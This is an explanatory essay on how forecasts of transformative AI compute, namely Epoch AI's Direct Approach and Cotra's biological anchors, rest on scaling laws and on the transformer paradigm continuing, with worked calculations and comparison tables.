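# How compute estimates for transformative AI depend on the transformer paradigm lasting

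## Two ways to estimate the compute that transformative AI needs

Transformative AI (TAI) is AI whose wide use would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Nobody can measure directly how far off it is, so many forecasters estimate how much compute, or arithmetic, it would take to train a transformative model, and then in which year a developer could afford that much. They estimate the compute in one of two ways. Top-down estimates extrapolate trends measured in existing AI models. Brain-based estimates start from how much computation brains perform, or how much took place over a lifetime or over evolution. Top-down estimates seem to be good only if future AI resembles present AI, while brain-based estimates seem to hold for any design.

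Some forecasters want a sharper threshold for transformative AI (TAI) than a comparison with the industrial revolution. *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI*, an essay from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, dates TAI to the first year in which gross world product or world energy consumption exceeds its previous peak by 30%, or in which fewer than one billion people remain alive.

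### Compute, tokens and loss

Compute is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Training compute is the total number of FLOP in a training run, while FLOP per second measures the speed of a chip or, by analogy, a brain. As of July 2026, the largest known training run was Grok 4's, which Epoch AI estimates at about $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP.

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. It processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During pre-training, the long first phase of training, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program then adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next, and repeats this for trillions of tokens. The loss measures how bad the predictions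 are. It is the average, over all predicted tokens, of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. A loss of zero would require predicting every token with certainty, which no model can do because text is partly unpredictable.

Almost all of today's large language models are transformers, an architecture that Google researchers introduced in 2017. A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention step, in which every position draws information from earlier positions, with weights that depend on the tokens themselves. This lets the model connect a pronoun to a noun several paragraphs back. A feed-forward step then transforms the list at each position separately, and after the last layer the model converts the result into probabilities for the next token. The older LSTM (long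 short-term memory network) processes text one token at a time and has to carry everything forward in a memory of fixed size. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that LSTMs matched transformers on tokens early in a passage but fell behind on later ones.

Pre-training teaches a model to imitate human text by predicting what the writer wrote next. Reinforcement learning, which developers usually add afterwards, works by trial and error. The model produces a whole answer, which is scored by a person, a second model that predicts what people would prefer, or a program that checks whether a sum is correct. Training then makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely, so developers need a way to recognise good answers but don't need examples of them.

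### The scaling law

A scaling law is a fitted formula that gives a model's loss from its size, its data or its training compute. The best-known one comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who trained over 400 transformers with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

- $L$ is the loss at the end of pre-training, $N$ the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens.
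- $E$ is the loss that an ideal predictor would still have, because of the randomness in text itself.
- $A/N^{\alpha}$ is the penalty for having a model of finite size.
- $B/D^{\beta}$ is the penalty for training it on a finite amount of text.

The last two terms together are the reducible loss, the part that more training can remove. $A$ and $B$ set how large the penalties are, and the exponents $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how fast they shrink. All five constants come from fitting the formula to real training runs. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed 240 of the runs from a published graph and found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early. Their values are $E = 1.82$, $A = 482$, $B = 2085$, $\alpha = 0.348$ and $\beta = 0.366$, compared with 1.69, 406, 411, 0.339 and 0.285 in the original fit.

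A second formula, $C \approx 6ND$, gives the training compute $C$ in FLOP. Kaplan and colleagues get the factor of six by counting operations. Running one token through the model takes about two FLOP per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working backwards through the model to find out how to adjust each parameter takes about four more, which makes six FLOP per parameter per token. Chinchilla, the model that Hoffmann and colleagues built to test their law, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so its training took about $5.9 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP.

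With a fixed budget, a bigger model means fewer tokens. Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, work through the best split. Replace $D$ by $C/(6N)$, look for the $N$ at which the loss stops falling, and the condition is

$$\alpha \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} = \beta \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

which means that one per cent more parameters would lower the loss by exactly as much as one per cent more tokens. It follows that the best $N$ grows as $C^{\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}$ and the best $D$ as $C^{\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)}$. Put these back into the scaling law and both penalties shrink at the same rate:

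$$L - E \;\propto\; C^{-\alpha\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}$$

Top-down estimates rest on this result. With the corrected constants, the exponent is about 0.178 and Chinchilla's predicted loss is 1.97. Only 0.16 of that loss is reducible, and halving the reducible part would take about 49 times as much compute. With the original constants, the exponent is 0.155 and each halving takes about 88 times as much. A difference of about 0.02 in the exponent therefore nearly doubles the compute needed for each halving, and an extrapolation to TAI may require several halvings.

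Developers often deliberately train a small model on more tokens than the best split calls for, because a small model takes less compute to run. Chinchilla was trained on 20 tokens per parameter, but a table in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists about 1,875 for the 8-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-3. The formula for the best split gives the minimum training compute needed to reach a given loss, and real models may use much more.

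### From a requirement to a date

The leading top-down estimate is Epoch AI's Direct Approach. It estimates how small the reducible loss must be before a judge would struggle to tell long stretches of a model's output from a human expert's, then uses the scaling law to calculate the compute needed to reach that loss. Epoch AI presents the result as a soft upper bound, since someone may find a way to reach TAI that needs less compute than imitating people. The essay's own estimate allows for this and centres on about $10^{32}$ FLOP with 2023 algorithms, give or take three orders of magnitude.

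The leading brain-based estimate is a draft report that Ajeya Cotra published in 2020. Cotra takes the human brain as proof that some amount of computation is enough to produce general intelligence. She divides her probability among six estimates ("anchors") of that amount, which range from the computation in one person's upbringing to that in all of evolution. According to Epoch AI's summary, she also states the requirement for a particular year, as the compute needed with the architectures and algorithms of 2020.

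Both requirements are given for a specific year because algorithms improve over time, and a better algorithm needs less compute for the same result. The usual measure of this improvement is the compute-equivalent gain. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, define it as $C'/C$, where $C$ is the compute used to train a model with the new method and $C'$ is the compute that would give the same performance without it. If the old method would have needed five times the compute, the gain is 5.

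Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference year. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) model this gain by multiplying $N$ and $D$ in the scaling law by factors that grow exponentially over time. From more than 200 evaluations of language models, they estimated that the compute needed for a fixed performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. In their main model the factors depend only on the year, so they are the same for small and large training runs. Versions in which the exponents could change predicted held-out data about equally well, so the data do not settle which version is right.

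*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that physical training compute grows by a factor of about 4.5 per year and that better algorithms add a further factor of about 3, so effective compute grows more than tenfold per year. Epoch AI's estimate, updated in November 2026, is that physical compute has grown by a factor of 5 per year since 2020.

The forecast date is when available compute reaches the requirement. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Holden Karnofsky describes this as the year in which AI labs can afford the training run. That year depends on trends in spending on the largest runs, the price of hardware and the efficiency of algorithms. Suppose the requirement is $10^{32}$ FLOP with this year's algorithms, and this year's largest run uses $10^{26}$, a gap of a factor of a million. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, the gap closes in six years. If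 algorithms stop improving and physical compute keeps growing at 4.5 times a year, it takes a little over nine.

Both families share this second half of the calculation. Epoch AI's interactive forecasting model uses the Direct Approach by default, but a user can substitute Cotra's distribution without changing anything else. So even if a brain-based requirement did not depend on present-day AI, the resulting date would still depend on a trend in the efficiency of present-day algorithms.

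### What counts as a change of paradigm

People who argue about whether the current paradigm will last tend to conflate several things under the word "paradigm". We can split it into three layers that can change separately. The architecture is the arrangement of computations that turns an input into an output. The training recipe is the procedure that sets the parameters. It covers the data, the optimiser, the order of the training stages, and the split of compute between model size and tokens. The third layer is the quantity that training optimises, such as next-token loss or a reward.

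Changing the training recipe alone can reduce the compute needed. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended that developers put most extra compute into larger models, but Hoffmann and colleagues showed that parameters and training tokens should grow in about equal proportion. Ho and colleagues calculate that this correction, which changed neither the architecture nor the loss, cut the compute needed at the frontier of the time by a factor of two to four.

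Four other cases test the definition. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) provides measurements for three of them. It treats the compute-equivalent gain as a function of compute, $f(C)$, so the new method needs only $C/f(C)$ units of compute to match the old method's performance at $C$. If $f$ is constant, the innovation shifts the scaling curve sideways without changing its exponent. If $f$ changes with $C$, the gain is scale-dependent, so no single multiplier describes it.

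An activation function, a small formula inside the feed-forward step, is strictly part of the architecture, but nobody would call a new one a new paradigm. Replacing GeLU with SwiGLU gave a gain of 1.17. When Gundlach and colleagues undid four post-2017 improvements at once, including this one, the compute exponent fell only from 0.093 to 0.089. A forecaster who had missed all four would have the level of the curve slightly wrong and its slope about right.

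Mixture-of-experts is harder to classify. It splits the feed-forward step into many parallel blocks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. This changes the meaning of $N$ in $6ND$, which must now count only the parameters active for a given token, as Zhao and Ren define it. Gundlach and colleagues did not test mixture-of-experts themselves, but they take a gain of about 2 or less from earlier studies. That looks like another flat discount, but they add that newer ways of increasing the number of experts may bring gains that grow with scale. For now, it is therefore safest to call mixture-of-experts a change within the paradigm.

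The switch from LSTMs to transformers is a different matter. Training still minimised next-token loss, so the two can share one graph, and on that graph the slopes differ: the exponent is 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.093 for transformers. The advantage of the transformer therefore grows with compute, and anyone extrapolating from LSTMs would have gone further wrong the further ahead they looked. (Both exponents are well below the 0.155 of Hoffmann and colleagues, who used different data and a different way of cutting text into tokens. The slope is evidently not a property of the architecture alone.)

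Training by trial and error instead of imitation can leave the architecture unchanged, but it adds a training stage and, more importantly, changes what training optimises. Training then no longer minimises the $L$ in the scaling law, so a gain measured in loss may miss most of the effect. An early example is InstructGPT, which OpenAI first fine-tuned on human demonstrations and then trained against a model of human preferences. Davidson and colleagues put its compute-equivalent gain at more than 3,900 for following instructions, more than 130 on some other language benchmarks, and nothing on many more, using about 0.3% of the original training compute. These figures are rough, come from other people's experiments, and cover the demonstrations as well as the reinforcement learning, but they vary so widely that the gain depends mostly on which task one measures.

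A change can leave the scaling curve's slope unchanged, alter it, or make the curve a poor measure of progress, and each would weaken a forecast in a different way. A top-down estimate uses the five fitted constants, the factor of six, a target for the loss and a yearly rate of algorithmic progress. A brain-based estimate uses the brain's computing speed, a length of training and a rate of algorithmic progress, and several of Cotra's anchors also use figures from existing neural networks. The effect on each estimate depends on which of these numbers change when the architecture, the recipe or the training objective changes.

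## What an estimate from scaling laws holds fixed

To extrapolate a scaling law to TAI, a forecaster has to decide which loss would be low enough. Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, set out how the Direct Approach finds that loss. (An autoregressive model writes one token at a time, choosing each in the light of the tokens before it.)

The estimate is based on the assumption that indistinguishability implies competence. If an expert judge can't tell a model's scientific papers from those of working scientists, the model must be at least as competent as the scientists, because the judge would eventually notice any gap. The converse doesn't hold, since a Go program can beat every human and still play moves that no human would. Imitating experts may therefore be harder than matching them, so the estimate is only an upper bound on the compute needed.

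### How long a judge needs

The k-performance of a model is the average number of tokens a judge must read to reliably distinguish its output from a human expert's. The unit can differ for other tasks. Barnett and Besiroglu imagine a chess program with a k-performance of 250 moves against a grandmaster. Most games are shorter than that, so the grandmaster would seldom detect the program within a single game.

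An ideal judge can calculate exactly how probable each token is in the expert's writing and in the model's. The judge starts with even odds and, after each token, multiplies them by the ratio of those two probabilities. At 90% confidence the odds are 9 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 9 is 2.20. A judge who stops at that point is right nine times in ten, so the logarithm of the odds has moved towards the truth by an average of $0.9 \times 2.20 - 0.1 \times 2.20 = 1.76$.

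Each token moves the ideal judge's log odds by an average of the KL divergence, which is the average logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the two sources give to a token. If the divergence is 0.1, the judge needs about 18 tokens to tell the sources apart. A model's loss is the randomness of the text plus the divergence between the text and the model, so the divergence per token is the reducible loss in the scaling law, $L - E$.

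Human judges are slower. Barnett and Besiroglu divide each of the judge's updates by a slowdown factor $s$, so a person needs $s$ times as many tokens. A slowdown of 53 is equivalent to noticing about 2% of the evidence. With $\gamma$ for the confidence at which the judge stops, the whole argument comes down to

$$k \approx \frac{s\,(2\gamma - 1)\,\ln\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}}{L - E}$$

The derivation assumes that the statistics of language don't change over time, which Barnett and Besiroglu concede is only an approximation. It also doesn't account for the asymmetry of KL divergence. The loss measures how badly the model predicts human text, while a judge's ability to identify the model's text depends on the divergence in the other direction. The two are nearly equal if the distributions are close everywhere. But a model that occasionally writes something no person would write could have a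 very low loss and still be easy to identify.

### A worked example

Epoch AI anchors $k$ to the length of a typical scientific paper. At 8.4 pages of 500 words, and three quarters of a word per token, that is 5,600 tokens. Its median for the slowdown, from an internal poll, is 53.1. At 90% confidence, the model must reach

$$L - E \approx \frac{53.1 \times 1.758}{5600} \approx 0.0167$$

With the coefficients that Hoffmann and colleagues published, Chinchilla's reducible loss is about 0.25. At that loss, its output would pass for a human expert's for about 380 tokens. The target reducible loss is therefore about a fifteenth of Chinchilla's.

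At the best split of compute, a share $\beta/(\alpha+\beta)$ of the reducible loss comes from the finite model and the rest from the finite data. With $\alpha = 0.34$ and $\beta = 0.28$ the shares are 0.00753 and 0.00914, and each gives one of the unknowns:

$$N \approx \left(\frac{406.4}{0.00753}\right)^{1/0.34} \approx 8.3 \times 10^{13}$$

$$D \approx \left(\frac{410.7}{0.00914}\right)^{1/0.28} \approx 4.1 \times 10^{16}$$

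$$C \approx 6ND \approx 2.1 \times 10^{31} \text{ FLOP}$$

This means a model with 83 trillion parameters, trained on 41 quadrillion tokens. A rougher calculation gives nearly the same total. Compute grows as the 6.5th power of the cut in reducible loss, so a 14.8-fold cut multiplies Chinchilla's $5.9 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP by about 40 million, to $2.5 \times 10^{31}$. This estimate is slightly high because, on these coefficients, Chinchilla was trained on too few tokens for its size.

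Epoch AI prints $A = 306$ instead of 406. Hoffmann and colleagues give 406.4 in their appendix, and *Agentic Large Language Models* repeats it, so 306 looks like a mistake. Epoch AI gives $A$ a standard deviation of 25, which would put the published value four standard deviations from 306. Using 306 lowers the answer to $0.9 \times 10^{31}$, a small change by the standards of this calculation. Using the unrounded exponents, 0.3392 and 0.2849, has about the same effect.

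The refit by Besiroglu and colleagues matters much more, lowering the requirement by a factor of about 120 even though it uses the same training runs. When announcing the refit, Besiroglu and colleagues acknowledged that Epoch AI's own upper bound had relied on the faulty values and might need revising. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fits the same law to runs on C4, a different collection of web text, and its coefficients give almost the same figure as the refit.

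| Coefficients used for the same 5,600-token paper | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, rounded exponents | $2.1 \times 10^{31}$ |
| The same, with $A = 306$ | $0.9 \times 10^{31}$ |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, unrounded exponents | $1.1 \times 10^{31}$ |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | $1.7 \times 10^{29}$ |
| *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* | $1.9 \times 10^{29}$ |

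The agreement between the last two rows is only slightly reassuring. Besiroglu and colleagues report a standard error of 0.03 for $E$, the floor of the loss, which is nearly twice the 0.0167 between that floor and the target. $E$ drops out of the formula for $k$, but the fitting procedure estimates it together with the other four constants, so an error in $E$ also distorts the penalties.

The guesses about the judge matter even more than the coefficients. They also enter at the 6.5th power, so ten times the compute makes the text a model can write convincingly only 1.4 times as long. Epoch AI's 15th and 85th percentiles for the slowdown are 9.84 and 290. With the rounded coefficients of Hoffmann and colleagues, a slowdown of 9.84 implies that one paper requires about $10^{36}$ FLOP, while a slowdown of 290 implies $3 \times 10^{26}$, which is less than the estimate for Grok 4's training run.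 Epoch AI's 80% interval for $k$, 2,000 to 222,000 tokens, corresponds to a range of 13 orders of magnitude in compute.

The claim that indistinguishability implies competence is most convincing when the judge is skilled, because a hurried reader might well pass a fluent paper with invented results. Barnett and Besiroglu do allow the judge tools and unlimited time. But a more skilled judge has a smaller slowdown, which raises the compute estimate. The example reaches $10^{31}$ FLOP only because its judge overlooks nearly everything. For the ideal judge, whose slowdown is 1, the same paper would require more than $10^{42}$ FLOP.

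### Which premises belong to the paradigm

Unlike the length of a paper, most of the estimate's other inputs depend on how people build AI, and they depend on different parts of the paradigm.

| Premise | Where it enters the example | Layer it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Two power-law penalties above a floor | The form of $L(N, D)$ | Architecture and training recipe |
| The fitted coefficients | $A$, $B$, $\alpha$, $\beta$ | Architecture and training recipe |
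| Six FLOP per parameter per token | $C \approx 6ND$ | Architecture |
| The best split between size and data | The shares 0.00753 and 0.00914 | Training recipe |
| Fresh text of the same kind | 41 quadrillion tokens | Training recipe |
| Autoregressive prediction | $L - E$ as divergence per token | What training optimises |
| Loss as the measure of skill | The target of 0.0167 | What training optimises |

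Of the first two premises, the form of the law seems more robust. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) finds that the same formula describes the losses of models that refine a whole passage in steps instead of writing it from left to right. The best split still increases parameters and data at the same rate as compute grows, but for a given budget it uses 2.2 to 6.7 times as much data as Chinchilla's rule, and a correspondingly smaller model. So the formula can still hold after a change in how models generate text, but with different constants.

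A formula that fits existing models may still extrapolate badly. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fits the law to the smaller of Hoffmann and colleagues' runs and uses it to predict the larger ones. The law describes the runs well when fitted to all of them, but its predictions from the smaller runs get worse as the gap in compute widens. Hoffmann and colleagues had noticed a slight curvature, with straight lines through the smallest, middle and largest thirds of their best runs having different slopes, but left it for future work. Their runs at fixed budgets ended at $3 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP, almost ten orders of magnitude below the worked example.

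The coefficients depend on details of the training recipe. The learning-rate schedule, for example, shrinks the adjustments to the parameters as training proceeds. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for runs of every length, which Hoffmann and colleagues say partly explains the earlier advice to favour bigger models. They also found that AdamW, a variant of the usual optimiser, reached lower losses than the older Adam. Their coefficients describe transformers trained with these settings. A new architecture could change the exponents as well, as happened when transformers replaced LSTMs, and in an extrapolation this long, a small change in an exponent has a greater effect than a large change in $A$ or $B$.

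The factor of six is more reliable as long as models stay dense, meaning they use every parameter for every token. When Hoffmann and colleagues counted the operations in detail for models from 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters, their totals were within 10% of $6ND$.

The data premise raises problems of both quantity and kind. Hoffmann and colleagues found similar scaling on web text and computer code, provided the model sees each text only once. The example would therefore need 41 quadrillion tokens of fresh text, about 30,000 times what Chinchilla was trained on. The law also describes how well a model predicts internet text, while the judge reads scientific papers. The choice of text matters even within the web. For the compute that trained Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, the published law gives an optimal size of 40 billion parameters, while the fit in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language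 Models* gives 70 billion. A law fitted to scientific writing might have a different floor and different slopes, and Epoch AI says it set its guesses for the judge with this mismatch in mind.

The derivation depends most on the autoregressive premise. $L - E$ equals the divergence between human and model text because pre-training scores the model on the probability it gives to each human token. Once developers train the model towards another goal, such as solving problems, its output is no longer meant to resemble human text. A judge could then spot the model quickly because it is better than the experts.

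That leaves the use of loss to measure skill, which leading developers argued about in late 2026. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, defends it in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), whose title refers to another way of expressing loss. In his view, most techniques in modern AI only harness an intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on OpenAI's held-out code, and the company's models began to resolve open mathematical problems when that loss reached about 0.76. Lower loss has therefore gone with greater skill within one company's series of models.

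In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), an author of the 2020 scaling laws and now chief science officer at Anthropic, agrees that loss is an excellent research tool and can forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training, but he notes that it does not reflect the reinforcement learning that follows. According to his figures, as reported by the Rupture Brief, GPT-4o and o1, a model trained to reason at length, have the same loss of about 0.904 but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* measured the effect across open-weight reasoning models. At a fixed loss of the underlying pre-trained model, capability still rose about half as fast as at the open-weight frontier, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. If closed models behave similarly, the loss that the Direct Approach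 extrapolates does not capture a good part of recent progress.

Even the slowdown, though measured in people, may depend partly on the paradigm, because it depends on which mistakes a model makes. People notice a false reference more readily than a slightly odd distribution of commas, and a new architecture with the same divergence could make more noticeable mistakes. Barnett and Besiroglu propose an experiment in which volunteers uncover a text word by word and stop once they are 90% sure whether a person or a model wrote it. Volunteers would be rewarded for speed and for well-calibrated confidence. Comparing their speed with the ideal judge's would give the slowdown, and repeating the test on different kinds of text would show whether it is constant.

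### How the forecasters allow for this

Barnett and Besiroglu write that the scaling law applies only to the model and dataset that Hoffmann and colleagues used, and that a forecaster should be uncertain about both its form and its parameters. They consider the choice of $k$ an even larger uncertainty. Epoch AI expects the bound to exceed the true requirement by no more than a few orders of magnitude, assuming that autoregressive deep learning will "remain the dominant approach in AI". If another approach takes over, the bound may be much too high to be informative, even if it is still a valid upper bound.

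To get from an upper bound to a central estimate, Epoch AI shrinks its distribution toward $10^{25}$ FLOP, roughly the size of the largest training run in 2023, by multiplying each requirement's distance from that point, in orders of magnitude, by 5/7. A requirement of $10^{32}$ becomes $10^{30}$, and the worked example falls to about $3 \times 10^{29}$. The discount grows with the distance from $10^{25}$, so a requirement of $10^{39}$ falls by four orders of magnitude instead of two. The discount allows for someone finding a method that needs less compute than imitation, whatever that method might be.

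The adjustment greatly lowers the default forecast, which assumes a harder test than one average paper. The median of Epoch AI's distribution for $k$ is about 21,000 tokens, or nearly four average papers. With the median slowdown and the published coefficients, that gives about $10^{35}$ FLOP, and the factor of 5/7 brings it down to about $10^{32}$.

### How the published forecast moved

Epoch AI released an interactive version of the model in May 2023. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* lists the model's output that year as a median TAI arrival date of 2036 and a 70% chance of TAI by 2050. The final version has a median of 2029, with a 57% chance by 2030, 85% by 2050 and 91% by 2100.

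Epoch AI's change log lists no change to the scaling law between those versions. In July 2023 Epoch AI introduced the explicit correction for the upper bound and replaced a staff poll on algorithmic progress with the measured trend in computer vision. In October it raised its estimates of algorithmic progress and of growth in spending. Changing the inputs for algorithms and spending can move the median by more than a decade, even with the same compute requirement. Hadshar shows that substituting the views of participants in a 2022 forecasting tournament for these inputs moved the median from 2036 to 2052 for the experts and 2065 for the superforecasters (people with a strong record in forecasting).

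In May 2024 Convergence Analysis, a group that studies scenarios for advanced AI, ran Epoch AI's published code with the refitted coefficients. The estimated arrival of TAI moved earlier because the compute requirement was about two orders of magnitude lower, though that code differs somewhat from the interactive model. In the interactive model, plausible changes to $k$ and the slowdown delayed the median arrival date by decades. Changes in the other direction never moved it earlier than 2025, because the model already accounts for the fact that training runs of $10^{25}$ FLOP had not produced TAI.

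## How far brain-based estimates are independent of architecture

A brain-based estimate could be independent of architecture in its starting point or in its final number. All of Cotra's anchors start from facts that have nothing to do with AI. The brain's computing speed, the length of a childhood and the number of animals that lived in the past would be the same if nobody had invented the transformer. The claim that the final number is independent is much stronger. To get from a fact about brains to the size of a training run, Cotra uses measurements of neural networks for most of her anchors.

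### The formula

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, calculates the training compute for four of her six anchors as

$$\text{training FLOP} = F \times H \times K P^{\alpha}$$

- $F$ is the number of FLOP the model performs per subjective second, the time in which it processes as much data as a person does in one second. For a model that reads text, that is three or four words.
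- $P$ is the number of parameters.
- $K P^{\alpha}$ is the number of data points needed to train that many parameters. (This $\alpha$ is not the one in the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues.)
- $H$ is the effective horizon length, the number of subjective seconds the model must run to produce one data point.

Her central values are $F = 10^{16}$, $P = 3 \times 10^{14}$, $K = 1{,}700$ and $\alpha = 0.8$. They imply about $6.5 \times 10^{14}$ data points, or roughly two per parameter. Training takes $6.5 \times 10^{30}$ FLOP if each data point takes one subjective second, and $2 \times 10^{38}$ FLOP if each takes a subjective year.

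Cotra's own medians differ somewhat from these products because they come from sampling whole probability distributions. They are about $10^{31}$ FLOP for short horizons, $3 \times 10^{34}$ for medium ones and $10^{38}$ for long ones. These are her three "neural network" anchors, which differ only in $H$. They estimate how much compute it would take to train a neural network as good as a brain and, as Epoch AI points out, don't correspond to any biological process.

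### Computing speed

The biological part of $F$ comes from a report by Joe Carlsmith, Cotra's colleague at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. The brain has $10^{14}$ to $10^{15}$ synapses, each fires about once a second, and Carlsmith's central estimate counts each firing as 1 to 10 FLOP. That gives about $10^{15}$ FLOP per second, with a couple of orders of magnitude of uncertainty. The estimate also assumes that processing inside neurons doesn't dominate the total. The brain has about a thousand synapses per neuron, so a neuron would have to use more than a thousand times as many FLOP per second as a synapse for this assumption to fail.

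Cotra then multiplies the brain estimate by ten. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, she explained this factor as the net result of two guesses. A transformative model could be somewhat less capable than a person, so it might need one order of magnitude less compute. But human designs tend to be a couple of orders of magnitude worse than evolution's, as cameras are worse than eyes, and she expected the same of 2020 architectures.

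The factor of ten matters more than it seems to, because Cotra derives $P$ from $F$. Her central model has about one parameter for every 30 FLOP per second, so $P = F/30$ and the requirement grows as

$$F \times F^{\alpha} = F^{1.8}$$

An architecture that did not need this adjustment would cut the compute requirement by a factor of about 63. An error in the estimate of the brain's computing speed would be magnified in the same way.

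### Parameters and data

To get the ratio of 30, Cotra started with existing networks, which typically perform between 1 and 100 FLOP per parameter each time they run. She then assumed that a model working at human speed would run between 0.1 and 10 times a second, based on how fast people read, speak and react and how often synapses fire. Together these give a range of 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second. She chose a value towards the upper end because each parameter adds to the data researchers need, which gives them a reason to use fewer parameters.

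Other designs can fall well outside the usual range of computation per parameter. Mixture-of-experts models fall below it, while IBM's chess computer Deep Blue was far above it because it did an enormous amount of computation with relatively few parameters.

The genome anchor shows how much this ratio matters. Cotra keeps $F$ at $10^{16}$ but sets the number of parameters to the number of bytes in the human genome, about $7.5 \times 10^8$, which is 400,000 times fewer than in her neural network anchors. The median requirement is $3 \times 10^{33}$ FLOP, more than four orders of magnitude below the long-horizon figure, even though she assumes a typical horizon of about five subjective years instead of one. Both anchors use the same brain-based estimate and differ mainly in the kind of network built to match it.

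$K$ and $\alpha$ come from machine learning too. Theoretical results suggest that the data needed grows in proportion to the number of parameters, so that $\alpha = 1$. Cotra settled on 0.8 largely because of measurements by Kaplan and colleagues, and she put wide error bars around it in case other architectures or kinds of data behaved differently. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues corrected those measurements, which put $\alpha$ back at about 1. If the data requirement for a model of GPT-3's size (175 billion parameters) stays the same, this correction raises the requirement for a brain-sized model a little more than fourfold. That increase is small compared with Cotra's error bars, but it comes entirely from a better training recipe for transformers.

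### Effective horizon length

AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* quotes Cotra's definition of effective horizon length, which is the amount of data a model must process, on average, before one can tell with a given confidence whether a small change to it has made it better or worse. A language model gets feedback on every word it predicts. A model playing StarCraft might have to finish a ten-minute game before getting feedback on whether it won, and one working through a textbook problem might spend an hour before checking the answer. An animal whose only feedback is whether it reproduced has a horizon of years.

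A long horizon is different from noisy feedback. If a program that labels photographs is told only half the time whether its label was right, it needs more photographs, but it can process them all in parallel. A model learning to make a pot of coffee has to take several steps in order, and if the only reward comes at the end, it has to go through all of them to get one data point. Researchers can shorten the horizon by rewarding each step in the right direction.

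(The "time horizons" that the evaluator METR reports are something else. They measure how long a task a trained model can complete, in terms of the time a person would need for it.)

Cotra called $H$ her biggest source of uncertainty. Her short range runs from one subjective second to about 17 minutes, her medium range up to about a week and a half, and her long range up to 32 years. Her case for a long horizon starts from the claim that a transformative model would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person. Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, is far less efficient. A person would need about 3,000 years to read GPT-3's training text. Training would therefore have to produce a model with its own, more efficient way of learning (meta-learning). Evolution seems to have selected for this ability over generations that lasted months or years, and it might take just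 as long to tell which of two models learns better.

Cotra also gives reasons why the horizon might be shorter. People can reward a step that they expect to pay off later, much as parents praise a child for doing homework. Researchers can train a model on short pieces of reasoning and then chain them together. Skills from short tasks may also carry over to long ones, so that only a little of the training has to use long tasks.

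The last possibility is very hard to quantify. In one of Cotra's illustrations, a share $q$ of the training data goes to the shortest tasks, the same share of what remains goes to tasks ten times as long, and so on up to a billion seconds. Lowering $q$ from 0.8 to 0.2 lengthens the average horizon from 15 minutes to 4.4 years, which raises the compute requirement about 150,000-fold.

$H$ depends heavily on the training recipe because it depends on how developers arrange feedback, and reinforcement learning in particular directly affects it. Cotra expected developers to get better at shortening horizons by 2030 or 2040. She noted that a more accurate model would shift probability towards short horizons over time, but her model keeps the probabilities fixed.

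### The six anchors compared

Each weight in the table is Cotra's probability that the anchor gives the minimum compute needed with 2020 algorithms. The remaining 10% is her probability that even the evolution anchor is too low.

| Anchor | Weight | Median FLOP | Inputs that a change of paradigm would alter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 5% | $10^{28}$ | The allowance for learning less efficiently than a person |
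| Neural network, short horizon | 20% | $10^{31}$ | The adjustment in $F$; $P$, $K$, $\alpha$ and $H$ |
| Genome | 10% | $3 \times 10^{33}$ | The adjustment in $F$; $K$, $\alpha$ and $H$ |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 30% | $3 \times 10^{34}$ | The adjustment in $F$; $P$, $K$, $\alpha$ and $H$ |
| Neural network, long horizon | 15% | $10^{38}$ | The adjustment in $F$; $P$, $K$, $\alpha$ and $H$ |
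| Evolution | 10% | $10^{41}$ | Almost nothing in the median |

Three quarters of the weight is on anchors that use $K$ and $\alpha$, which describe how neural networks learn. The lifetime and evolution anchors estimate training compute directly, without the formula, so they depend least on current networks.

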